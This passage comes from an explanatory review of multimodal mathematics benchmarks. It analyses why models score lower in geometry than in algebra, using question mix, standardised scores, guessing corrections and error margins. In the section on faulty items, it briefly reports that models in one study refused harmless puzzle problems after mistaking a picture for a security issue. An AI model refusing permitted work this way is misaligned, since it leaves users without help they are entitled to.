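| Recognise a relation in the figure | 135 | 100.0 | 23.0 | 60.0 | 74.8 |
| Spot the unnecessary condition | 200 | 77.5 | 44.0 | 74.0 | 70.0 |
| Find the facts needed just before the conclusion | 200 | 100.0 | 57.5 | 87.0 | 91.0 |
| Spot the theorem the solution doesn't use | 171 | 56.7 | 35.1 | 45.0 | 54.4 |
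| Find the first wrong step | 147 | 52.9 | 23.8 | 18.4 | 22.4 |

Feng and colleagues group the tasks into four levels, based on a model of how students learn geometry, and report that scores generally fall as the level rises. The decline is irregular for the best models. For example, OpenAI's o3 scores highest on a level-two task, finding the facts needed to reach the conclusion, and lower on reading numbers, a level-one task.

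Choosing theorems is one of o3's lowest-scoring skills, but human experts score only 2 points higher. The gap is 19 points for reading numbers and 25 for recognising relations, such as whether three points lie on a line. Experts made no mistakes on either of those tasks. Apart from finding wrong steps, o3 falls short of people most clearly in reading figures.

The theorem task may also be a poor measure of skill at applying theorems. The solver must pick which of four theorems a solution does *not* use, and the answer marked correct depends on the one solution that the program recorded. A solver who finds another proof might well use the theorem that the recorded solution left out.

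The last task has a similar problem. No model did appreciably better than guessing, and the best score was 27.9%. Feng and colleagues conclude that models are bad at finding errors. But they define the faulty path as part of the same record of deductions, ending at a different conclusion, so its steps may be valid but lead away from the goal. If so, the task tests whether a solver can tell where a solution stops being useful, which is harder to judge than where it becomes false. The experts scored only 53%.

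Feng and colleagues also ranked the models by their scores on each task and by their accuracy on complete geometry problems, then measured how well the rankings agreed, where 1 means identical order. The correlation was 0.98 for spotting unnecessary conditions and 0.89 for finding the facts needed before the conclusion, but only 0.40 for reading numbers. They take this as evidence that the two planning skills are especially important. But the comparison covers about a dozen models, and stronger models tend to be better at most things, so it can't show that improving one of these skills would improve the final answers.

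It does show that reading numbers accurately isn't enough to solve a problem. Qwen2.5-VL-7B read numbers off the figure more accurately than o3 (87.5% against 81.0%) but solved only 11.7% of the complete problems, while o3 solved 53.3%. Scores also depend on how hard the problems are. On the middle-school geometry problems in GeoQA, o3 solved 83.3%.

### Drawing a figure instead of reading one

*GGBench* (Wei, Jia and colleagues, 2025) reverses the usual task by having models construct figures, such as a regular pentagon inside a given circle. Language models write code for GeoGebra, a program for drawing mathematical figures, while image generators draw directly. GPT-4o scores the intermediate and final drawings from 0 to 100, and its scores had a correlation of 0.93 with those of human raters.

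The benchmark has 798 straightedge-and-compass constructions, 426 transformations such as rotations and reflections, and 187 analytic constructions. Models generally did best on the straightedge-and-compass problems, where GPT-5 scored 72.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored above 66. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 53.5 on transformations. Models generally did worst on the analytic constructions, where GPT-5 scored 51.9 and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 46.1. Analytic geometry was also one of the weakest areas in MathBookEval, where models answered questions about figures instead of drawing them.

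However, the published numbers are not fully consistent. DeepSeek's three scores, weighted by the number of problems, average at least 59.6, but its published overall score is 49.8. The breakdown must use a different calculation or a different set of drawings, perhaps only those whose code ran. The order of the three types may still be right, but the sizes of the gaps are uncertain.

Wei, Jia and colleagues also group the problems by kind of reasoning, and a problem can belong to several groups. They report that the hardest groups are measurement and ratios, and applying theorems, where scores are about 10 to 15 points lower than on simpler constructions. Both require calculation or deduction as well as a correct drawing. DeepSeek-V3.1, a text-only model, came third overall, so a model can do fairly well on this benchmark by planning a construction and writing code, without being able to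 see a figure.

### Has the gap closed in newer models?

*MathNet* (Wen, Zainal and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent scores by subject, for models tested on 6,400 olympiad problems from national and international competitions. Only some of these problems have figures, and the subject scores don't separate them from the rest. Models that accept images received the figures, and text-only models received descriptions of them. GPT-5 graded each solution from 0 to 7, and a grade of 6 or more counted as correct.

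| Model | Algebra | Number theory | Geometry | Discrete mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.7 | 82.2 | 74.6 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.7 | 73.3 | 67.0 | 64.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.5 | 42.6 | 36.8 | 31.0 |
| GPT-5 | 80.3 | 73.6 | 61.1 | 65.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67.6 | 61.5 | 50.3 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5 nano | 53.9 | 49.6 | 32.4 | 34.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.2 | 44.6 | 44.3 | 36.4 |
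| DeepSeek-V3.2 (text only) | 51.6 | 45.3 | 32.2 | 32.7 |

Every model still does worse in geometry than in algebra, but geometry is no longer clearly the weakest subject. Of the seven models that accept images, three score lowest in geometry and four in discrete mathematics, which includes combinatorics. Some of these differences are tiny, such as 0.1 points for GPT-5 mini. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 8 points lower in discrete mathematics than in geometry, and its geometry score is level with its number theory score.

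Whether the gap between algebra and geometry is narrowing depends on the developer and the measure. For Google's models, it fell from 13.7 points in Gemini 2.5 Flash to 10.7 in Gemini 3 Flash and 9.1 in Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the stronger models make few mistakes in either subject, which leaves less room for a gap in points. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed geometry problems 1.3 times as often as algebra problems, while Gemini 3.1 Pro failed them 1.6 times as often, so geometry has become a larger relative weakness. GPT-5's algebra score is close to Gemini 3.1 Pro's, but its gap is 19 points, and it failed geometry problems twice as often as algebra problems.

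GPT-4o's gap is 23 points on MathBookEval but only 6 on the olympiad problems, where it solved just 10.9% of the algebra problems and 4.5% of the geometry ones. Comparing the two gaps would be misleading, because a model that fails almost every problem can't have a large gap in points.

DeepSeek-V3.2, a text-only model, also scored 19 points lower in geometry than in algebra, about the same gap as GPT-5's. Poor vision can't explain its gap, since it worked only from text. The text descriptions may have left out details, or the geometry problems may be harder.

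Models from the second half of 2026 still have trouble with demanding figures. In *MathVis*, Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked models to draw 512 figures from 27 branches of mathematics, most of them well beyond school level. One task is to illustrate a theorem about how many zeros a complex function has inside a circle. A figure passes only if the code works and the drawing meets every condition on its content. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 31.25% of the tasks on the first try, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed 26.56%. Most of GPT-6 Astra's failures came from errors in the figure itself rather than in the code, since 94.4% of its files passed the technical check.

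These scores come from a harder task than answering school geometry questions, so we can't tell from them whether the gap in MathBookEval remains. But they show that strong results elsewhere in mathematics don't guarantee correct figures. Results can also vary widely within one kind of spatial problem. On the three-dimensional block puzzles in *PolyComp* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 81.0% on one family of shapes and 34.4% on another, where guessing would give 25%.

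Researchers can also calculate subject scores that a benchmark doesn't publish, if they have the individual answers. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MathArena* page provides these answers for 1,734 items from recent mathematics competitions, with both text and images. Anyone who labels the items by subject and by whether they have a figure could compare geometry with algebra separately for items with and without figures.

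## Can the question mix alone produce a geometry gap?

A model that is equally good at geometry and algebra can still score more than 20 points lower in geometry if it does worse on questions with figures and geometry questions have figures more often. In M3Kang, the benchmark of 1,747 Kangaroo contest problems, geometry problems come with a figure more often than algebra problems do. Torres-Camps and colleagues found that models do better in algebra and arithmetic than in logic and geometry, and they counted the problems with and without a figure in each class. The last column below gives the scores of a hypothetical model that gets 90% of text-only problems and 60% of problems with figures right, whatever the class.

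| Class | With a figure | Text only | Share with a figure | Invented model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 24 | 154 | 13% | 86.0% |
| Arithmetic | 35 | 199 | 15% | 85.5% |
| Combinatorics and probability | 83 | 153 | 35% | 79.4% |
| Logic | 277 | 219 | 56% | 73.2% |
| Geometry | 513 | 90 | 85% | 64.5% |

The geometry score is (513 × 0.6 + 90 × 0.9) / 603, or about 64.5%. That is 21.5 points below the model's algebra score, although the model has no particular weakness in geometry. Its scores also fall in the same order as in real models' profiles, with algebra and arithmetic at the top, combinatorics in the middle, and logic and geometry at the bottom.

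A 30-point drop in accuracy on problems with figures is realistic. *Evaluating Visual Mathematics in Multimodal LLMs* (Igualde-Sáez, Rhomrasi and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on Kangaroo problems in four languages. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 75.9% of the problems without images and 45.4% of those with images, and GPT-4o solved 65.3% and 40.2%.

The lower total on figure-based problems could come from weakness in geometry rather than trouble with figures, because more than half of M3Kang's figure-based problems are geometry problems. A model that got 60% right in geometry and 90% in everything else, whether or not the problems had figures, would score 73% on figure-based problems and 87% on text-only ones. To tell the two explanations apart, we need a separate score for each combination of class and item type.

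### Standardised scores

With those separate scores, we can recompute every skill as if it had the same mix of items. Demographers use this method, direct standardisation, to compare death rates in countries with younger and older populations. The formula is

standardised score of skill k = Σₜ sₜ × aₖₜ

where aₖₜ is the model's accuracy on items of type t within skill k, and sₜ is the share of type t in a reference mix that is the same for all skills. The whole benchmark is a natural reference. In M3Kang, 53.3% of problems have a figure and 46.7% don't, so the invented model's standardised score is 0.533 × 60 + 0.467 × 90, or 74%, in every class. The gap disappears, as it should.

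A real weakness in geometry would still show up in the standardised scores. Suppose the model instead got 50% of figure-based geometry problems and 80% of text-only ones, each 10 points lower than in the other classes. Its raw geometry score would be 54.5%, which is 31.5 points below algebra. Its standardised score would be 64%, against 74% for algebra. So 10 points of the raw gap come from weaker performance on geometry and the other 21.5 from the question mix.

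Standardising makes a score less precise when some combinations are rare. More than half of the standardised algebra score would come from just 24 figure-based problems, so its 95% margin of error would be about 11 points either way, compared with about 5 for the raw score.

A reasonable objection to standardising the scores is that reading a diagram is arguably part of doing geometry, so a score adjusted for figures leaves out some of what a geometry test is meant to measure. The raw score is the better guide to how a model will do on the next Kangaroo geometry paper, while the standardised score is better for finding out whether the model knows less geometry than algebra.

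### What the figures leave unexplained

Torres-Camps and colleagues charted accuracy for each class of problem with and without figures. In both geometry and logic, models did much better on text-only problems than on those with figures. Overall, every model that beat random guessing did better on text-only problems at every school level. The researchers suggest that the large number of figures in geometry and logic could account for the low scores there.

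That probably explains much of the gap, but they don't compute standardised scores, so it is unclear how much would remain. The logic scores are a reason for doubt. The invented model scores almost 9 points higher in logic than in geometry because logic has fewer figures, but the real models were consistently weak in both. The logic problems may be hard for some reason other than their figures.

Comparing text-only and figure-based problems within geometry also has a weakness, because the two groups contain different problems. Contest writers leave out the figure when a problem is easy to describe in words, and problems that are easy to describe may also be easier for a language model to solve. Benchmarks that present the same problem in both forms avoid this weakness.

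The figure-based problems aren't harder, at least by human standards. Torres-Camps and colleagues had results from more than 68,000 students aged 10 to 18 on 114 problems from the 2024 contest, and the students did better on problems with figures than on those without.

Another way to control for figures is to compare only problems that have them. When Igualde-Sáez and colleagues did this, geometry was no longer last, and visual logic was the weakest of five topics for every model. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 33.7% in visual logic, 37.6% in patterns and sequences, 43.4% in combinatorics and probability, and 43.6% in geometry. However, the topics overlap. The "visual algebra and arithmetic" category includes finding unknown lengths, areas and angles in triangles and rectangles, which most benchmarks would count as geometry.

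### Gaps and rankings

The mix of items within a skill can create a gap between skills. Changing only the number of items per skill leaves each skill's score unchanged, so it can't create a gap, but it can change which model ranks first overall.

On MathBookEval, changing the weight of each domain changes which model ranks higher. InternVL2.5-78B scored 51.8% overall and MathBook-7B scored 50.4%, but if the four domains count equally, MathBook-7B leads by 57.3% to 56.1%. The larger model was better at geometry and algebra, which make up about 83% of the problems, and the smaller one was better at probability and fundamental skills. The change is even bigger for GPT-4o, which goes from 0.4 points ahead of MathBook-7B to 6.6 points behind, mainly because of its poor score in fundamental skills.

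By the counts inferred from the published scores, InternVL2.5-78B solved 23 more problems than MathBook-7B in geometry and algebra, but MathBook-7B solved nine more in the two small domains. Equal weighting puts MathBook-7B ahead because those nine problems count for more than the 23, so it doesn't show which model is truly better. Each model's gap between geometry and algebra is the same in both rankings.

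The number of items per skill can also hide an improvement in geometry from anyone who looks only at the overall score. In *MathGLM-Vision* (2024), researchers trained an existing model, GLM-4V-9B, on mathematics problems. The model's score on MathVista's geometry items rose from 44.4% to 58.6%, but its overall MathVista score fell from 46.7% to 41.3%. The researchers attribute the fall to the general questions about pictures, charts and textbook pages that make up as much as 60.6% of the benchmark, which the training had left out. When they added general picture questions to the training, the overall score rose to 52.2% and the geometry score to 62.3%.

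### Which branches of geometry?

Every problem in MATH-Vision has an image, so the share of problems with images can't explain score differences between its subjects. In *Measuring Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning with MATH-Vision Dataset*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024) collected the 3,040 problems from 19 competitions. Three groups of annotators sorted them into 16 subjects, using suggestions from two models and a majority vote by experts.

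The scores below come from the leaderboard on the page for MATH-Vision's *Measuring Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning* (2024). Step R1-V-Mini (April 2025) is the best model there with published subject scores, and Open-Vision-Reasoner-7B (July 2025) is the newest. GPT-4o's entry dates from May 2024. The item counts are inferred from the percentages and add up to 3,040. The subjects are listed from hardest to easiest for people.

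| Subject | Items | Random guessing | People | GPT-4o | Open-Vision-Reasoner-7B | Step R1-V-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angles | 173 | 0.6 | 33.5 | 17.3 | 63.0 | 66.5 |
| Combinatorics | 168 | 4.8 | 43.5 | 25.6 | 50.0 | 53.6 |
| Areas | 500 | 9.4 | 47.2 | 29.8 | 60.4 | 65.8 |
| Algebra | 345 | 1.5 | 55.1 | 42.0 | 57.7 | 58.0 |
| Logic | 119 | 7.6 | 61.3 | 29.4 | 44.5 | 56.3 |
| Graph theory | 90 | 1.1 | 62.2 | 23.3 | 40.0 | 34.4 |
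| Transformation geometry | 168 | 7.1 | 69.0 | 17.9 | 36.9 | 46.4 |
| Lengths | 449 | 6.7 | 73.5 | 30.1 | 68.4 | 69.3 |
| Analytic geometry | 84 | 11.9 | 78.6 | 39.3 | 41.7 | 64.3 |
| Solid geometry | 244 | 8.2 | 87.3 | 29.1 | 50.0 | 53.3 |
| Descriptive geometry | 104 | 22.1 | 91.3 | 24.0 | 26.0 | 33.7 |
| Statistics | 58 | 8.6 | 93.1 | 44.8 | 51.7 | 58.6 |
| Combinatorial geometry | 308 | 9.7 | 98.4 | 28.9 | 33.1 | 43.2 |
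| Counting | 67 | 6.0 | 98.5 | 22.4 | 26.9 | 28.4 |
| Arithmetic | 140 | 7.1 | 99.6 | 49.3 | 59.3 | 62.9 |
| Topology | 23 | 13.0 | 99.8 | 34.8 | 21.7 | 30.4 |

Step R1-V-Mini solved 58.1% of the problems in MATH-Vision's nine geometric subjects, including topology, almost the same as its 58.0% in algebra. It solved 67% of the problems about angles, areas and lengths, which make up 55% of the geometry problems, but only 47% of those in the other six subjects. If the benchmark had left out the problems about angles, areas and lengths, the model would have scored 11 points lower in geometry than in algebra. If the nine subjects counted equally, the gap would be 5.5 points.

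The choice of branches therefore affects the geometry score as much as the choice of figures does. A model like this one will look good at geometry if the test is mostly angle and area calculations, but bad if it is mostly descriptive geometry (how solid objects appear in flat drawings).

GPT-4o did have a geometry gap, solving 28% of the geometry problems and 42% of the algebra problems. Both kinds have images, so unequal numbers of figures can't explain the gap. GPT-4o was about equally poor at both groups of geometry problems. From GPT-4o to Step R1-V-Mini, accuracy nearly quadrupled on angles but rose by less than 10 points in descriptive geometry and fell slightly in topology, by one problem out of 23.

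### Other differences between items

Skills can also differ in how often a guess is right. Random answers to MATH-Vision's angle problems are right 0.6% of the time, because nearly all of them ask for a number. In descriptive geometry the figure is 22.1%, about what one would expect if nearly all the items are multiple-choice with five options. If a solver knows the answers to a share k of the items and guesses the rest with a success rate of c, its score is p = k + (1 − k)c, so

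k = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Applying the formula lowers Step R1-V-Mini's descriptive geometry score from 33.7% to 15% and leaves its algebra score at 57%. The gap grows from 24 to 42 points, so guessing had made the weakness in geometry look smaller than it is. GPT-4o's descriptive geometry score falls from 24% to about 2%. The formula is crude because it assumes that a solver either knows the answer or guesses blindly, while a solver who can rule out two options will guess better than chance.

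Some problems that come with an image can be solved without it. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the text of the MATH-Vision problems, and it got 8.2% right, close to the 7.2% for random answers, so on the whole the benchmark does require its images. But GPT-4 got 12.8% right in algebra, where random answers score 1.5%, and 1.9% in descriptive geometry. Some of the algebra problems evidently state everything in words, which raises the algebra score of a model that reads images poorly but not its descriptive geometry score. Newer language models could probably solve more of the problems from the text alone.

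Difficulty is harder to adjust for because it varies with other features of the problems. In M3Kang, the problems for younger students have figures more often, so adjusting for figures alone also changes the mix of school levels. Adjusting for both would divide the 24 algebra problems with figures among eight levels, an average of three per level. Similar adjustments would be easier on MATH-Vision, which labels each problem with one of five difficulty levels. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MATH-Vision* page provides individual answers from 13 models, but the best of them, GPT-4V, got only 23% correct, so the results would be of little use for judging current models.

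As noted earlier, longer solutions alone can't explain the gap between algebra and geometry in MathBookEval. They could still widen it if more geometry replies hit the token limit. Suppose a model can solve 70% of the problems in both subjects, but 15% of its geometry solutions and 5% of its algebra solutions are cut off before the answer. If the cut-offs are unrelated to whether the solution would have been right, the model scores 59.5% in geometry and 66.5% in algebra, a 7-point gap caused entirely by the token limit.

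The instructions matter for the same reason. When Wang and colleagues asked models to reason step by step, GPT-4V's overall score rose by 1.2 points, but its score on angles fell by 4.6 and its score in graph theory rose by 8.9. Gemini Pro gained 8.3 points in analytic geometry and lost 6.9 on lengths. Cherian, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Vision-and-Language Models on Children's Mathematical Olympiads*, told models to answer without explaining, and GPT-4o's algebra score fell from 63.4% to 31.5%. Geometry had been one of its weak areas and so had less room to fall. Banning explanations can therefore make a model's skill scores look more even without improving its geometry.

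Faulty items can lower a geometry score too. Suppose 5% of the geometry answers in a benchmark's key are wrong and the algebra answers are all right. A model that truly solves 95% of both will score about 90% in geometry and 95% in algebra, so its error rate will look twice as high in geometry. As models improve, errors in the key make up a larger share of their measured errors. Figures can also be faulty. In building M3Kang, Torres-Camps and colleagues used a model to flag damaged problems, including some whose figure was partly covered, and corrected them by hand. They also removed 42 mistranslated problems.

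Refusals are another fault that mostly affects figure-based items. Cherian and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if the model refused to respond, sometimes because it misidentified a puzzle picture as a security problem. This seems to have mattered little for GPT-4o, whose overall score was 42.4% before they checked its responses by hand and 42.5% afterwards.

### Do people find the same items hard?

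People mostly don't do badly on the geometry questions in MATH-Vision, which suggests that these questions aren't simply harder than the rest. Wang and colleagues tested people on a smaller set of 304 problems, 19 per subject. The people scored 100% in topology and combinatorial geometry, where models do badly, and 36.8% on angles, where recent models do well. The scores on the full test are similar. Step R1-V-Mini answers angle questions correctly twice as often as people do, but topology questions less than a third as often.

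Across the 16 subjects, the correlation between people's scores and Step R1-V-Mini's is −0.47. With so few subjects, this is only weak evidence that the model does better where people do worse, but it is enough to reject the idea that the model's low scores merely reflect the subjects people find hard. People get nearly perfect scores in counting, combinatorial geometry and topology, which are among the model's worst subjects.

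This difference makes comparisons between models and people unusually sensitive to the question mix. On the leaderboard, people score 68.8% on the full test, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro (73.3%) and GPT-5 (72.0%). But angles and areas make up 22% of the test, and people do badly on both. If all 16 subjects count equally, people rise to 74.5% and Step R1-V-Mini falls from 56.6% to 51.6%, so people's lead over it grows from 12 points to 23. The page has no subject scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5, but people would be ahead of both unless equal weighting raised the models' scores.

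The small set weights the subjects equally by design, which is why people score 75.7% on it. Some papers, such as *Re-ranking Reasoning Context with Tree Search Makes Large Vision-Language Models Stronger* (2025), report results on that set and others on the full test, so their scores aren't directly comparable. The leaderboard seems to mix the two. It lists Skywork-R1V2-38B at 49.7%, below Open-Vision-Reasoner-7B at 51.8%, but all of Skywork's subject scores are multiples of 1/19, so they almost certainly come from the small set. Weighting those scores by the full test's item counts gives about 55%, which would put Skywork ahead. Weighting both models' subjects equally also puts Skywork ahead, by 4 points. Skywork's score is less precise because it rests on a tenth as many problems, but the published order of the two models is due to the difference in question mix.

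### Problems for younger children

Cherian and colleagues compared models with children on SMART-840, a set of 840 problems from the American Kangaroo contests of 2020 to 2024. Children did about equally well in geometry, numbers, algebra and logic. The models did reasonably well in numbers and algebra, but even the best model scored about half as high as the children in geometry and logic.

More surprisingly, several models did worse on problems for younger children than on those for older ones. The researchers conclude that models lack the foundations on which children build later skills. But 89% of the problems for grades 1 and 2 have an image, compared with 49% of those for grades 11 and 12, and the trend looks quite different when problems with and without images are considered separately.

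| | Grades 1–2 | Grades 11–12 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro, with image | 20.6% | 20.5% |
| Gemini Pro, text only | 69.2% | 61.0% |
| Gemini Pro, all problems | 25.8% | 41.3% |
| GPT-4o, with image | 36.4% | 32.9% |
| GPT-4o, text only | 92.3% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o, all problems | 42.5% | 50.0% |

GPT-4o did worse on the older children's problems, both with and without images, yet its overall score went up because more of those problems were text-only. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. If the problems for grades 11 and 12 had images as often as those for grades 1 and 2, GPT-4o would have scored about 36% on them instead of 50%, and Gemini Pro 25% instead of 41%. The text-only scores for grades 1 and 2 come from only 13 problems, but the scores on problems with images are enough to show that neither model did better on that kind of problem in the higher grades.

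Cherian and colleagues do mention the growing number of text puzzles as a possible explanation, and part of their argument holds, because models are bad at picture puzzles for six- and seven-year-olds. In grades 1 and 2, children solved 68% of the problems with images, nearly twice GPT-4o's share. But models are no better at picture puzzles for 17-year-olds.

In M3Kang, by contrast, most models did better on figure problems for older students than on those for younger students. Torres-Camps and colleagues inspected the figure problems and found that the lower-level ones mainly test visual understanding, while the higher-level ones require more abstract reasoning and rely less on the picture. Adjusting scores only for whether a problem has a figure would therefore be incomplete, because a figure may contain most of the problem or almost none of it.

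Within a grade, the problems that children found hard were not reliably the ones that models got wrong. Cherian and colleagues correlated the share of children who solved each problem with whether a model solved it, and found correlations from −0.09 to 0.27. They also found that models tended to do slightly worse on problems that separate strong students from weak ones.

Torres-Camps and colleagues could not reproduce these patterns on the 2024 Catalan contest. Their 56 correlations with the students' success rates, for seven models at eight levels, ranged from −0.57 to 0.92, with no clear pattern across levels and an average of almost exactly zero. Chance could account for most of that spread. The contest had 114 problems, or about 14 per level, and with so few problems a correlation has to be above about 0.53 or below about −0.53 to be clearly different from zero. The correlations with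 how well a problem separates strong from weak students averaged slightly above zero, whereas Cherian and colleagues found mostly negative values. The two studies also coded the organisers' difficulty ratings in opposite directions, so a positive correlation with those ratings means that models did better on easy problems in one study and on hard problems in the other.

Both studies nevertheless conclude that a problem's difficulty for children is a poor predictor of its difficulty for a model. Their correlations pool problems with and without figures, which probably makes the relationship look weaker than it is. The Catalan students did better on problems with figures and the models did worse, so pooling would lower the correlation even if the same problems were hard for both students and models within each kind.

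## When is a gap between two skills more than noise?

A benchmark contains only some of the questions its designers could have asked. A different set of similar questions would change every skill score a little, so two skills can get different scores even if the model is equally good at both and the question types match. These chance differences are larger when a score is based on fewer questions.

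### Error margins

Statisticians measure this chance variation with the standard error. For a model that gets a share p of n items right, it is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

About 95% of the time, the score lands within 1.96 standard errors of the accuracy the model would have on an unlimited supply of similar items. For GPT-4o on MathBookEval, with the item counts inferred earlier from the published scores, the margins are:

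| Domain | Right answers | Score | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental skills | 23 of 68 | 33.8% | ±11.2 |
| Probability and statistics | 61 of 106 | 57.5% | ±9.4 |
| Geometry | 252 of 570 | 44.2% | ±4.1 |
| Algebra | 172 of 256 | 67.2% | ±5.8 |

The standard error of a gap between two scores is √(SE₁² + SE₂²), which is larger than either score's own. For algebra and geometry, it is √(2.9² + 2.1²), or 3.6 points. The gap between them is therefore 23 points, give or take 7, which is too large to plausibly be chance. The gap between geometry and fundamental skills is 10 points, give or take 12. GPT-4o could be 22 points worse at fundamental skills than at geometry, or slightly better, so we can't tell from these data which of the two is its weakest domain.

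Detecting a small gap takes many test items. If a model's true accuracies on two skills are near 50% and 10 points apart, a test needs about 390 items per skill to have an 80% chance of showing a significant gap. A 5-point gap requires four times as many. In MathBookEval, only geometry has more than 390 items.

When items are related, the true margins are wider than the formula gives. For example, Kelly and colleagues' 544 items come in families of four close variants. If answers within a family had a correlation of 0.5, the set would carry only as much information as about 218 unrelated items.

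The simple formula is also unreliable for small groups with very high or low scores. In the study by Cherian and colleagues, GPT-4o solved 12 of the 13 text-only problems for grades 1 and 2. The formula gives 92% ± 14, which extends to 107%. For 13 out of 13, it would give a margin of zero. The Wilson interval avoids both problems. It includes every true accuracy that would make the observed score reasonably likely, and it calculates the standard error from each possible accuracy instead of the observed score. The interval is 67% to 99% for 12 out of 13, and 24% to 46% for the 23 out of 68 in the table, which is close to the simple result.

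### The lowest of many scores

Suppose a model's true accuracy is 50% in all 16 subjects of MATH-Vision, and it takes the small version of the test, with 19 problems per subject. Each score has a standard error of 11.5 points. On average, the lowest of the 16 scores will be about 30% and the highest about 70%, even though the model is equally accurate in every subject. A model's lowest score is therefore not enough to show that it is weaker in that subject.

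The Bonferroni correction, a simple safeguard, divides the usual 5% error rate by the number of comparisons. MathBookEval's four domains form six pairs, so a gap has to exceed 2.64 standard errors instead of 1.96. Three of GPT-4o's six gaps exceed that threshold: algebra over geometry, algebra over fundamental skills, and probability over fundamental skills. Its 13-point lead in probability over geometry is more than 1.96 standard errors but less than 2.64, so it would count only if it were the sole comparison.

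All 11 models that Qiao and colleagues tested did worse in geometry than in algebra, but the results aren't independent because the models all answered the same problems. A small set of geometry problems could happen to be unusually hard, which would lower all 11 geometry scores, and testing more models on the same problems would not correct for that.

An unusually low score is usually low partly through bad luck, which tends not to repeat, so the score tends to rise on a retest with fresh questions. This is called regression to the mean. Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman (2011), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores*, demonstrated it with an exam for prospective teachers. They rearranged the exam's questions into short forms of similar difficulty, each with 10 mathematics and 10 science items. On Form A, 384 people scored 8 in mathematics and 4 in science, which looks like a clear weakness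 in science. On Form B, the same people averaged about 7.2 in mathematics and 5.6 in science, by the published counts, and almost a third of them did no better in mathematics than in science. The average test-taker scored 0.8 points higher in mathematics than in science, so the part of this group's gap beyond that average shrank from 3.2 points to 0.8.

The same effect can make useless training look successful. In the 16-subject example, a developer might train the model on its lowest-scoring subject and then retest it on new problems. We would expect the score to rise from 30% to 50% even if the training had done nothing.

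With hundreds of skills, chance produces even larger gaps. Suppose the three models that Moayeri and colleagues compared were equally good at everything, each of the 332 skill groups had 100 items, and the correlation between two models' answers was 0.5. The largest gap between one model and the average of the other two would still be about 12 points, compared with about 20 in the published results.

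Moayeri and colleagues also checked whether skill scores carry over to different questions. They calculated each model's scores once from benchmarks with images and once from the text-only MMLU Pro, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of at least 0.79 for all three models. The scores are therefore not just noise, but this check is weaker evidence that the models differ from one another. Some skills are hard for every model, which would produce a high correlation even if all three had the same strengths and weaknesses.

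### What exactly is the claim?

The right test for the claim "this model is weak at geometry" depends on what the claim means. It can mean that the model does worse in geometry than in algebra, that it does worse in geometry than another model, or that its pattern of scores across skills differs from that of other models.

One model's geometry and algebra scores come from two separate sets of items, so the calculation for GPT-4o above applies. It can rule out only chance as an explanation for the gap. Accounting for differences in question mix requires the standardised scores described in the previous section.

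When two models take the same geometry test, the comparison can be more precise because both face the same problems. On MathBookEval's geometry problems, GPT-4o got 252 right and MathBook-7B got 231. If we treat these as results from two separate tests, the gap is 3.7 points, give or take 5.7, which is not significant. A paired test, McNemar's, ignores the problems that both models got right or both got wrong. If b is the number only GPT-4o solved and c the number only MathBook-7B solved, the test statistic is

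z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

Here b − c is 21, so z exceeds 1.96 if the models disagree on fewer than about 115 of the 570 problems. If their answers were unrelated, they would disagree on about 280. The true number is probably below 280, since models tend to fail on the same hard problems, but we can't calculate it from the published percentages. A paired test requires each model's answer to each item. Stanford AIMS Lab provides these for the 104 test-takers in its MathArena data.

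To test whether two profiles differ, we compare their gaps between skills. GPT-4o and MathBook-7B have nearly the same overall score (50.8% and 50.4%) and nearly the same gap between algebra and geometry (23.0 and 22.8 points). But GPT-4o scores 10.4 points higher in geometry than in fundamental skills, while MathBook-7B's geometry score is 16.8 points below its fundamental-skills score. These two gaps differ by 27 points, give or take 17. That margin is wider than any other so far because the comparison combines four scores.

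A difference of 27 ± 17 points is convincing if we already had a reason to compare these two models on these two domains, but much less so if we noticed it while looking through the whole table. Eleven models form 55 pairs, and with six pairs of domains that makes 330 possible comparisons. A Bonferroni correction would require a difference of at least 3.8 standard errors, and this one is only 3.1.

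A gap that is significant for one model but not for another does not show that the models differ, though people often conclude that it does. MathBook-7B is significantly worse in geometry than in fundamental skills, while InternVL2.5-78B's 7-point gap in the same direction is not significant. But the two gaps differ by only 9 points, give or take 18, so there is no good evidence that one model's gap is larger than the other's.

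### Percentage points or log-odds

Whether one model's gap is larger than another's can depend on the scale. Scores near 0% or 100% leave little room for a gap in percentage points. Log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), reduce this problem by stretching both ends of the scale. In many statistical models of test results, equal increases in ability also add equal amounts to the log-odds of a right answer.

These are the gaps between algebra and geometry in the olympiad results of Wen and colleagues, measured in three ways:

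| Model | Algebra | Geometry | Gap in points | Geometry failures per algebra failure | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.5% | 36.8% | 13.7 | 1.3 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.7% | 74.6% | 9.1 | 1.6 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5 | 80.3% | 61.1% | 19.2 | 2.0 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o | 10.9% | 4.5% | 6.4 | 1.1 | 0.95 |

The two Gemini models have the same gap in log-odds, even though the gap shrank in points and grew as a ratio of failure rates. GPT-4o's gap is much smaller than GPT-5's in points but equal to it in log-odds. GPT-4o's 23-point gap on MathBookEval is also 0.95 in log-odds, although the exact match is a coincidence.

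None of these scales is the correct one, so a claim that one model's profile is more uneven than another's is safer if it holds on all of them, as it does for GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It is safer still to claim a crossover, where one model is better at geometry and the other at algebra, because switching from points to log-odds can't change which model scores higher on each skill.

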